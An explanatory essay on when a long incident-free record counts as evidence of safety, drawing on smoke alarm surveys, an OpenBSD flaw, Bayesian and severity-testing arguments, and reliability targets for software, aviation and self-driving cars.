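# When a long record without incidents is weak evidence of safety

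## What does it mean for a system to have a clean record?

A clean record is a period of use in which nobody has recorded an incident. Buyers, engineers and regulators often treat such a record as evidence of safety because they assume a serious defect would have appeared by now. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and that anyone could use it to crash a machine by sending the right network packets. In its release notice the following month, OpenBSD (2026) still cited a record of more than thirty years with only two remote holes (flaws that an outsider can exploit over a network) in the standard installation. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, judged that the crash had probably never happened in practice.

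A system with a serious fault can have a clean record. The fault does harm only when conditions trigger it, and the harm enters the record only if someone sees it and writes it down.

### Fault, failure and incident

A household smoke alarm that has hung on a hallway ceiling for ten years without sounding is enough to show the distinctions.

A fault is a defect in a system that can cause harm under some conditions, whether or not it has done so. In a smoke alarm, a flat battery or a blocked sensor is a fault. A failure occurs when the system does something it should not, such as staying silent while smoke drifts past it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, judge failure against what a system is for, not its written specification. An alarm that stays silent over a smouldering sofa has therefore failed, even if it meets every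 clause of its standard. A failure becomes an incident once someone notices and records it, for example in a fire officer's report or a complaint to the manufacturer.

Many faults exist for years without causing a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it. They add that even an active fault may do no visible harm, because a backup part compensates for it or because the system never needs the faulty part. A latent fault is one that has not yet caused a failure anyone noticed. The term is broader than "dormant" because it includes faults whose failures went unseen.

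The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on exposure, the amount and variety of use during which a fault could have caused a failure. For the hallway alarm, exposure means how often smoke reached it during its ten years on the ceiling, and what kinds of smoke. Such occasions are rare. In CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), a study for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, only 3% of households with smoke alarms reported an accidental fire in the previous twelve months. If fires struck homes at random at that rate, about three homes in four would go ten years without one.

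Detection probability is the chance that someone notices and records a failure once it has happened. It is high when a house burns down and investigators examine the remains, and low when a forgotten pan smokes briefly in an empty kitchen.

In 2018 the alarm company Kidde recalled about 452,000 smoke alarms in the United States because a yellow cap, left on in the factory, could cover one of an alarm's two smoke sensors. CPSC's *Kidde Recalls Dual Sensor Smoke Alarms* (2018) lists no incident or injury from the cap, although shops had been selling the alarms for more than a year. Kidde had received only one report, from someone who saw a cap on an alarm that had not yet been installed. Suppose that a thousand of the alarms had a cap, each in a different home. At the survey's rate, about thirty of those homes would have a fire in a year, and in many of the thirty the uncovered sensor might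 still have set off the alarm. We should therefore expect no recorded incidents whether or not the alarms were faulty.

### Four explanations

The hallway alarm could have stayed silent for ten years for any of four reasons, and the same four apply to any clean record.

| Explanation | What happened in the hallway | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| There is no serious fault | The alarm works, and no smoke has reached it | It sounds when someone sprays test smoke at it |
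| The fault was never triggered | The battery is flat, and no smoke has reached the alarm | It stays silent under test smoke, and a search for traces of earlier smoke finds none |
| The fault caused failures that nobody noticed | Smoke reached the alarm while the family was out | It stays silent under test smoke, and soot, a camera or a second alarm gives evidence of earlier smoke |
| People noticed failures and did not record them | A resident saw smoke, heard nothing, and told nobody | The resident describes the event when someone asks |

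A smoke alarm that has never sounded in ten years is an extreme case, because its record contains no successes either. If the alarm works, no smoke can have reached it, so those ten years did not test whether it detects smoke.

Testing alarms with smoke shows which ones work. Interviewers for the CPSC survey went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms, a few of them for carbon monoxide only, in 985 homes. They found that 79% worked at once, another 13% worked after the interviewers dealt with a dead or missing battery, and 9% did not work at all. Of the households that believed all their alarms were working, 16% had at least one that did not work when first tested. Households that doubted an alarm were wrong more often, with 40% turning out to have no problem.

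When an alarm stays silent under test smoke, the owner learns that it has a fault but learns nothing about the fault's history. To find out whether the fault ever caused a failure, the owner needs evidence of past smoke that does not depend on the alarm, because a broken alarm in smoke is as silent as a working alarm in clean air. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that come with no warning to the user "unsignaled failures." Systems whose job is to warn are especially prone to them.

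Exposure can also come from harmless events. A third of the households in the survey never press the test button on their smoke alarms, and 26% of those gave as a reason that the alarm goes off now and then. In the previous year, 42% of households had heard a smoke alarm when there was no fire, and about three-quarters of those blamed cooking. This reason for not testing is partly sound, because when burnt toast sets off an alarm, the family learns that the battery, the horn and at least one sensor worked that day. The family with the silent hallway alarm has no such evidence, though neither family has had an incident. Two households in the survey doubted their alarms because they never went off. Burnt toast is still only a partial test, since it covers one alarm in the house and one kind of smoke.

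Failures that people notice but do not record come to light mainly when somebody asks. Of the 39 surveyed households that had had a fire, 18 did not hear their smoke alarm. Most of these thought too little smoke had reached it, but five thought enough had. These five are probable failures, though the number is small and rests on the residents' own judgement of where the smoke went. A manufacturer would hear of them only if the residents complained. A record also depends on what counts as an entry. OpenBSD's developers published the repair of the 27-year-old flaw as a "reliability fix", so their count of remote holes did not change. The label is defensible, since a crash does not let an intruder in, but a reader who looked only at the count would not learn of the flaw.

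In a large group, units can have clean records for different reasons. Among a million smoke alarms that have never sounded, most probably work, some have flat batteries but have never been exposed to smoke, and a few have already failed to respond to smoke in an empty house. How reassuring the record should be depends on these proportions, which nobody can determine from the record alone.

### Three claims that a record may support

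People use clean records to argue that a system has no serious fault, that it seldom fails, or that it will stay safe in future use. Engineers have long treated these as separate claims. Avižienis and colleagues list separate estimates under fault forecasting for how many faults a system has now, how often they will manifest in future, and what the consequences are likely to be.

A clean record can be good evidence that a system seldom fails but hardly any evidence that its design is free of serious faults. Suppose 100,000 homes have the same mains-powered smoke alarm and 3,000 of them have a fire in a given year. In every fire, enough smoke reaches the alarm, the alarm sounds, and a fire officer records this. That is good evidence that the model seldom fails in a house fire. But suppose the design also has a fault that makes the alarm lock up if the mains voltage dips just as smoke first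 reaches the sensor. The low failure rate is real, yet all 100,000 alarms have a fault that could kill a family, and the record doesn't reveal it because none of the 3,000 fires coincided with a dip.

The failure rate also may not stay low. If the electricity company starts switching circuits at peak hours, dips will become common and the alarms will fail more often, even though the alarms themselves haven't changed. An arsonist who knew about the fault could also cause a dip on purpose. In software, deliberate triggering is the usual worry, because attackers look for rare conditions that never occur in ordinary use, as with the OpenBSD flaw.

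For many decisions, the claim about the rate is the one that matters. A family choosing an alarm wants it to sound in the fires that homes actually have, and a defect that is almost never triggered hardly affects them. Records from real fires can measure this directly. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger one, and battery-powered alarms in 81%. Those figures pool a great many fires, so they are a far better guide than one household's experience. If 3% of homes have a fire in a year and a battery-powered alarm stays silent in about one fire in five, then fewer than one home in a hundred will see its alarm fail that year. This estimate is rough because the two sources count fires differently, but nearly every owner of a battery-powered alarm will have a clean record.

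### Why people rely on records

The most obvious reason is that direct tests take money and effort, whereas a record builds up while people do other things. The CPSC survey, which repeated a 1992 study, sent teams to homes in and outside 24 metropolitan areas. It ran from January 2019 to February 2024, with a long break for the pandemic. CPSC says such studies are uncommon because a thorough test requires spraying artificial smoke, which is impractical to request in a telephone interview.

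Records also come from real use. When smoke alarms failed to operate in the fires that NFPA describes, the most common causes were power problems: dead, missing or disconnected batteries, or a break in the mains supply. A laboratory that tests new alarms with fresh batteries would miss these failures because it would be measuring how well the device detects smoke, while much of the risk comes from what happens to the device over years in a home.

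Use can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. Avižienis and colleagues observe that designers often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. High sensitivity, for example, seems desirable when a smoke alarm is tested, but in a home it can make the alarm go off at every meal until somebody disconnects it. Of the twelve surveyed households that had disconnected a smoke alarm, four said that it had been a nuisance. Thousands of households using a product in their own ways will run into some dangers that the maker did not foresee, and if they report them, the maker learns something that it could not have planned to test.

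Inspecting the code, rather than relying on its record, can also miss flaws. OpenBSD's developers have audited their critical code file by file since 1996, often several times and with different people. *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, by two outside researchers (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019), reported a different flaw in the same networking feature that contained the old one.

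## When is the absence of reports evidence that nothing is wrong?

The absence of reports is good evidence of safety only if a serious fault would probably have led to a report by now. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how strong the evidence is in a given case.

### The likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a fault are the probability that the system has one divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. To take account of a clean record, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

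odds of a fault after the record = odds before × (chance of a clean record if there is a serious fault ÷ chance of a clean record if there is none)

A ratio near 0 makes a fault much less likely. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, because the record was equally probable either way.

Suppose a hospital is choosing an infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs into a vein. Other hospitals have used the pump for five years and recorded no incident. Before looking at that record, the buyers put the probability of a serious fault at 0.5. If the pump has no such fault, a clean record is certain. (False complaints would make it less than certain, but if they are as common with sound pumps as with faulty ones, they cancel out of the ratio.)

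If staff had a 0.95 probability of noticing a serious fault by now, a faulty pump had only a 0.05 chance of a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05. The odds of a fault fall from 1 to 0.05, which is a probability of 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.05. If the buyers see the same five years without reports but staff had only a 0.10 probability of noticing, the ratio is 0.90 and the probability of a fault falls only to 0.90 ÷ 1.90, or about 0.47.

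### How use and detection combine

The chance that someone would have noticed a fault depends on both exposure and detection probability. Suppose a faulty system fails with probability *p* at each use, and people notice and record each failure with probability *d*. Each use then adds an incident to the record with probability *pd*. If the uses are independent, the chance that the record is still clean after *n* uses is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. When *pd* is small, this is very close to e^(−*npd*), where *npd* is the expected number of recorded incidents. A sound system is certain to have a clean record, so the faulty system's chance of a clean record is also the likelihood ratio for faulty versus sound.

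If a fault causes a failure once in 100,000 uses, and people have used the system a million times, we should expect about ten failures, whether or not anyone noticed them.

| Failures that people notice | Expected incidents | Chance of a clean record despite the fault | Probability of the fault, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| One in ten | 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
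| One in a hundred | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

In the formula, more use can make up for poor detection. A hundred million uses in which people notice 1% of failures give the same result as a million uses in which they notice every failure. But this holds only if each failure has an independent chance of being noticed. If the pump delivers too little of a drug while its display shows the correct dose, nurses may miss the thousandth failure for the same reason they missed the first.

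### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who rely on a clean record have not watched the system themselves. They assume that somebody else would have noticed a problem and that the news would have reached them. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, analysed this reasoning in the 2010 book *Relying on Others*. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions that Goldberg places on it:

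- **Source existence:** some person or organisation is disposed to report on such matters.
- **Reliable coverage:** that source reliably uncovers and publicises facts of this kind.
- **Sufficient interval:** enough time has passed for the source to make the discovery and report it.
- **Silence:** the person has come across no report.
- **Receptivity:** the person would have come across a report if the source had made one.

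An OpenBSD user at the start of 2026 would have been wrong to conclude that strangers couldn't crash the machine over the network just because the user had seen no report that they could. The project's developers do publish notices of flaws, and a user who followed them would have seen one about this flaw. But coverage was weak, because years of audits had missed the flaw and, if Plura is right, no user had ever had a crash to report. Even 27 years was not necessarily long enough, since Goldberg measures the interval against the source's ability to make the discovery.

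The user may still have been justified. On Goldberg's account, people can be justified in such a belief even when it is false, provided they are sensitive to the social circumstances that make the five conditions likely to hold. Outside researchers had reported another flaw in the same networking feature in 2019, so the user had some reason to think capable people were examining it.

A report has to pass through several steps to reach a customer, and a modest chance of loss at each one considerably weakens the inference from no reports to no fault. Suppose that a fault, if present, has a 0.9 chance of having caused a failure, that someone then has a 0.9 chance of recognising the failure, that the maker has a 0.9 chance of publishing it, and that the notice has a 0.9 chance of reaching a given customer. The customer would then have a 0.66 chance of hearing about the fault. A customer who initially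 put the probability of a fault at 0.5 and has heard nothing should lower it to about 0.26. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's proposed condition that evidence must spread beyond whoever first has it, which a complaint known only to the shop would fail. They agree with the condition, and think that a proper account of coverage already includes it.

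When coverage is good, a lack of reports can be strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if a source gives people evidence of a claim in nearly all the cases where it is true, and only in those, then a lack of good evidence for the claim is good evidence against it. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg writes that anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can conclude that it is probably still standing. A collapse would be easy to see and describe, and certain to make the news. A pump catching fire on a hospital ward is almost as sure to be reported, but one running two per cent slow could easily go unnoticed.

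Goldberg's column also gives cases where the reasoning misleads. A friend of Goldberg's denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades because he thought he would have heard about it, but the press had given it little coverage. Many people also still expect the local coverage they used to get, although the number of local news outlets has dropped dramatically. Similarly, a product's users may still trust that someone is collecting complaints long after the maker has closed the department that did so.

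How strongly a lack of news counts as evidence also depends on the subject. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends this kind of reasoning for the broad outlines of science that bear on public policy, but not for minor or specialised matters. Someone who watches a video claiming that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, rather than in the seventeenth century BCE, cannot dismiss the claim on the grounds that newspapers have not mentioned it. Most software faults are at least as specialised, so a maintainer who reads every bug report can learn more from hearing nothing than an ordinary user can. Levy adds that people can be wrong about whether their sources would have reported something, and that their reasoning may seem exactly the same to them either way.

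Bayruns García objects that a source can be reliable in general but unreliable about one group of people. In his example, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. The worker rejects the claim, reasoning that the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. Bayruns García argues that prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover and publish such facts, and that the structure of an unjust society makes the reports that do appear less likely to reach people like this worker. The worker is also badly placed to notice that reports are missing. A single detection probability can be misleading for a product too, because its maker may hear of nearly every failure that affects large customers and almost none of those that affect people whose complaints nobody believes.

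### When nobody knows the chance of detection

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, rejects the literal meaning of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out Sober's argument before disputing how much it establishes. Sober relies on the law of likelihood, which holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. In his example, an expedition looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. It is more likely to find one if the two species have a common ancestor, so a find would support common ancestry. On either hypothesis, the chance of a find and the chance of no find add up to 1, so finding nothing is more probable if there was no common ancestor, and is therefore some evidence against common ancestry. Sober takes the slogan to mean only that such evidence is often very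 weak.

The argument also applies to clean records. Anyone who would treat an incident as a sign of a fault must treat the lack of incidents as at least a slight sign that there is no fault. But this assumes that the search took place. Strevens points out that if the expedition's truck broke down on the way, or the team has not yet returned, the lack of fossils is no evidence. Similarly, if a manufacturer's complaints line was out of order for a year, the manufacturer cannot count that year towards a clean record.

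Strevens agrees with Sober about which way the evidence points, but objects that nobody can agree on how strong it is. If the intermediate animal did exist, the chance of finding its fossil depends on where it lived, whether any remains fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will estimate each of these differently. They will agree that an empty search counts against the animal's existence, but they will have no common way to decide whether it probably never existed or they have not looked hard enough. Strevens therefore distinguishes objective evidence, whose weight scientists can agree on, from evidence whose weight depends on each person's assumptions.

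Finding a fossil proves that the animal existed, even if people disagree about how likely the search was to succeed. Nobody could find the fossil of an animal that never existed. Similarly, once someone can crash an OpenBSD machine on demand, the flaw is beyond dispute, but two engineers could still disagree about how strongly the earlier years without a reported crash suggested that the system was safe.

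An assessor might think it equally likely that people notice every failure and that they notice only one in a hundred. If the fault that should have caused ten failures in a million uses is present, the chance of a clean record is 0.00005 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, or about 0.45 on average. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of the fault from 0.5 to only about 0.31, and most of what remains comes from the possibility that people rarely notice failures. Averaging the detection probabilities first would be a mistake, because it would give about five expected incidents, a likelihood ratio of about 0.006 and far too much confidence that the fault is absent.

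Strevens's position, taken to its limit, implies that fruitless searching is never objective evidence that something does not exist, unless the search has covered every place it could be. Strevens offers this as a reading of the statisticians' slogan and calls the result "rather extreme". The position is also less persuasive in engineering than in fossil hunting, because engineers can sometimes measure how often people notice and report failures, which gives the two sides a rate they can agree on.

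### Mayo's severity requirement

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, writes in a set of seminar slides (Mayo 2024) that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if there were any. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test, and uses it to describe the test procedure, not the probability that the claim is true. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo labels cases that fall short "Bad Evidence, No Test".

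We can treat a period of use as a test of the claim that a system has no fault of a given kind. The test's severity is the probability that it would have exposed such a fault, which is 1 − e^(−*npd*), where *n* is the number of uses, *p* is the chance that the fault causes a failure in any one use, and *d* is the chance that people notice a failure. For a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 uses, a million uses give a severity of 0.99995 if people notice every failure, and about 0.10 if they notice one in a hundred. In this simple case, severity is 1 minus the likelihood ratio.

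The broader claim that a system has no serious fault of any kind is much harder to test, because it can be false in many ways. In a 1996 book, Mayo requires a test to be good at catching each of them. A fault that causes a failure once in ten million uses would probably cause none in a million, so a million uses without a failure would test for that fault with a severity of only about 0.10, even if every failure would be detected. The same record can still be a severe test for faults that cause failures much more often.

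Alan Chalmers, another philosopher of science, objected that if only severely tested claims are warranted, no scientific theory is warranted, because a theory always goes beyond the evidence for it. Mayo (2021) replied that a theory does pass severely if it would be an amazing coincidence for it to survive many diverse tests while being false. Her reply might support broad claims about safety when the tests are diverse, but a million similar uses are not diverse tests. Rubin, in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024), reports a related objection by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues that if a broad theory passes only when each of its parts has passed, the chance of getting all the supporting results shrinks with each added part.

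*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* and *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) both point out that Mayo's definition requires the probability of a result if the hypothesis is false, but that Mayo gives no general way to calculate it. This is a problem for clean records, because "the pump has a serious fault" does not imply any particular chance of an incident until someone specifies how often the fault causes failures and how often people notice them. A Bayesian also needs this probability, and gets it by assigning probabilities to the possible kinds of fault.

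In *Error and Inference*, a Bayesian response to Mayo, Robert (2011) asks why a Bayes factor could not do what Mayo wants from a severe test. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, much as the likelihood ratio does here. Mayo (2026) argues that Bayes factors can strongly favour a claim even when nobody has done much to rule out its flaws. One reason she gives is that Bayes factors do not account for biased selection, such as reporting only the records that happened to stay clean. The other is that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities.

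The pump shows how the second problem can arise. Suppose the maker compares "no fault" only with "a fault that fails once in 10,000 uses", and that people notice every failure. A million uses without incident overwhelmingly favour "no fault", since the other fault would be expected to cause a hundred failures. But the comparison leaves out rarer faults, and the record is only weak evidence against those. Robert had already answered that Bayesians can add a new hypothesis at any time, because they calculate the probability of the data separately for each one. He also cites mathematical results showing that Bayes factors increasingly favour the true hypothesis as data accumulate. Both points are sound, but somebody has to think of the rare fault, and data about it accumulate only if people can notice its failures.

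### Does an unexamined system's record count for a little or for nothing?

The likelihood and severity approaches agree that an absence of reports is no evidence of safety when a failure could not have occurred or nobody could have noticed one. For example, the silence of a smoke alarm that smoke has never reached has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a severity of 0. The two approaches disagree when the chance of an incident was tiny but not zero.

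Suppose an office has run a payroll program a thousand times without checking its results. If the program has a certain fault, it makes a wrong payment once in 100,000 runs, and staff notice one wrong payment in a hundred. The expected number of noticed wrong payments, given the fault, is then 0.0001. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the fault exists would lower it to 0.499975 after the clean record. Under Mayo's minimal principle, we have no evidence for a claim when little or nothing has been done that would have found it flawed, so the record is no evidence that the program is free of the fault. Her other wording, "only to the extent", suggests that the record is a tiny amount of evidence, and on that reading she and the Bayesian barely disagree.

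Combining many such records favours the Bayesian way of counting evidence. If 100,000 offices have each run the program a thousand times, we should expect about ten incidents, so a clean record across all of them is strong evidence. If each office's record were no evidence at all, and evidence simply added up, the combined record would be no evidence either. Mayo can reach the same result as the Bayesian by treating all the offices as one large, severe test.

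The calculation assumes that staff notice one wrong payment in a hundred, but nobody has checked that in an unexamined system. The wrong payments may look so plausible that no one ever notices them. An assessor who gives that possibility a probability of one half cannot get the likelihood ratio below 0.5, so the probability of the fault never falls below one third, however many offices are included. Even the drop from one half to one third rests on the assessor's guess about detection. Mayo's stricter rule is useful here because it requires people to show that a test took place before they take credit for passing it. Rubin notes that Mayo's account requires auditing the whole context of the test, including the parts that nobody reported. For a clean record, that would include how users could complain and what happened to their complaints.

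The two sides also differ over what to say when there were good reasons for confidence from the start. Suppose engineers who know the payroll program well put the chance of a serious fault at 1% before the office installed it. After a thousand unchecked runs, a Bayesian can still call the program 99% likely to be free of such a fault. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) distinguishes highly probable claims from well-tested ones, and these runs have not tested the claim that the program is free of serious faults well. Both sides can agree that the confidence comes almost entirely from what the engineers knew beforehand, so a buyer should ask for the engineers' reasons and give the thousand runs almost no weight.

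## How long must a system run without failure to show that it is safe?

How long a system must run without failure depends on how rare failures have to be and on what the assessor can justify believing beforehand. This section assumes that people notice every failure and that the conditions of use never change. Real records seldom satisfy either assumption, but even when both hold, the strictest safety targets require more running time than anyone can wait for.

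### The rule of three

Suppose an infusion pump has delivered 1,000 infusions without a failure. A pump that fails once in 5,000 infusions would probably have the same record, so it is too optimistic to divide failures by uses and estimate a failure probability of zero. It is more useful to ask how high the failure probability could be before such a record became surprising.

With every failure noticed, the earlier formula for the chance of a clean record reduces to e^(−*np*), where *p* is the chance of a failure at each of *n* infusions. This falls to 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore

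*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a pump completes 1,000 infusions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3 divided by 1,000, or one failure in about 330 infusions. A pump with a failure probability above that bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The pump may be far better than the bound, but the record alone cannot show it.

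This use of probability looks odd for software, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, defend it on the ground that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make a program fail, or when those inputs will arrive. That defence is a good one when past uses are like a random sample of future ones. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that statistical methods designed for hardware give overconfident predictions about software. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. The defence does not cover this program, because the failure depends on how often the program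 has already run.

### Operating hours under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For functions that run continuously, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the number of failure-free hours needed to show that a function is below each limit.

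| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Years for one unit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 34 |
| 2 | under 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 | 340 |
| 3 | under 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 3,400 |
| 4 | under 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 34,000 |

The requirement is much easier to meet for functions that act only on demand, such as shutting down a reactor. The strictest level allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 demands without a failure would show that with 95% confidence.

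Ladkin points out that the standard applies these ceilings to whole safety functions, including hardware, and has no explicit numerical requirement for software alone. However, an advisory annex gives running times for existing software. As reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, the figure for the strictest level is 3 × 10^9 hours, ten times the figure in the table. That level covers failure rates from 10^-9 up to 10^-8, and it would take the annex's 3 × 10^9 hours to show that a rate is below that range.

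A large fleet accumulates operating hours faster. Ten thousand units running day and night would reach 3 × 10^8 hours in about 3.4 years, and a million units would do so in under two weeks. But this assumes that an hour on one unit is as informative as an hour on any other, and that future operation will resemble the combined hours. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing. Ten thousand copies started that day would have reached 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours in August 2019, and all of them would have failed on 29 February 2020.

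### Targets that testing cannot reach

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not think this requirement is unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

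They asked what a failure-free run shows to someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate. If that person treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, then after *t* failure-free hours the probability of at least *s* more is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and a 95% chance of about 53 more. To have an even chance of 10^9 failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see 10^9 of them, which would take about 114,000 years. The same starting assumption also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*t*, which is the rule of three.

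Littlewood and Strigini concede that such ignorance is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some reason to trust what they have built. So they asked how much trust an assessor would need before the test. In one of their examples, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. The assessor must already put that chance at 46% for a thousand hours without failure to raise it to 50%.

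A development method's past success gives only limited support for that initial trust. If a method has produced *n* adequate systems in *n* attempts, and the assessor had no opinion about it before, the probability that the next system is adequate is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next system is inadequate is still one in twelve. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is just like the old ones and that somebody has confirmed that all ten met their targets.

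The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in 10^9 missions of ten hours each. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

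Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough, because the common faults show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs found in one experimental program. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

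Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the results could be trusted. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim. They also wanted assessors to treat good development practice as evidence that software has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

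The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about injuries.

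The times are long partly because the assumed fleet is small. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, asks why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would mean the cars were already on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before selling them. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, still calls it infeasible to demonstrate safety from mileage alone.

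### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean record is seldom enough, so the assessor has to combine it with other evidence, and Bayes' rule is the natural way to do this. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer may be able to justify one or two of those probabilities, but hardly all of them. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the probabilities the assessor can justify. It finds the least favourable prior consistent with them and calculates the confidence that follows from that prior.

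*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. An assessor wants a 99% chance that a safety program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The ordinary calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* demands without a failure, the chance that the next 46 will also succeed is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 47), which reaches 99% at 4,602 demands.

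The conservative calculation has four steps.

1. Keep just three statements from the uniform prior. The failure probability has a 0.000001 chance of being at most one in a million, a 0.000099 chance of lying between that and one in 10,000, and a 0.9999 chance of being higher.
2. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with those three statements.
3. Update each of them on the failure-free record, and work out the chance of 46 more successes.
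4. Take the lowest answer.

The least favourable prior puts the 0.9999 on a program bad enough that it might fail in the next 46 demands, yet good enough to have survived the record by luck. A program that always fails is not the worst case, because one successful demand would rule it out and leave only the better possibilities. The lowest answer reaches 99% only after 46,861 failure-free demands, when the worst case is a program that fails about once in 4,200 demands.

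Without the unjustified detail of the uniform prior, the required record is therefore ten times as long. An assessor who stopped at 4,602 demands could guarantee only about a 93% chance that the next 46 would all succeed. If the program fails once, the required total rises to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative prior.

### What evidence from design and inspection adds

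Both of those calculations start by assuming that the program almost certainly fails more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who have kept a program simple and checked it thoroughly may have good reason to expect fewer failures than that. They may even think it has no dangerous fault, and a program without one will never cause a dangerous failure.

Suppose they can justify 90% confidence that the program has no such fault, but make no claim about how often it would fail if it had one. The conservative method can use that number alone, and it requires a much shorter record.

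| What the assessor can justify beforehand | Failure-free demands needed for a 99% chance of 46 more |
|---|---|
| Three probabilities taken from the uniform prior | 46,861 |
| The whole uniform prior | 4,602 |
| 53% confidence that there is no fault | about 1,150 |
| 90% confidence that there is no fault | about 160 |

The savings are only as well justified as the initial confidence, and they disappear at the first failure. Salako and Muhammad note that one failure proves the program has a fault, and an assessor who has assumed nothing about how faulty programs behave can then guarantee nothing about the program's future behavior.

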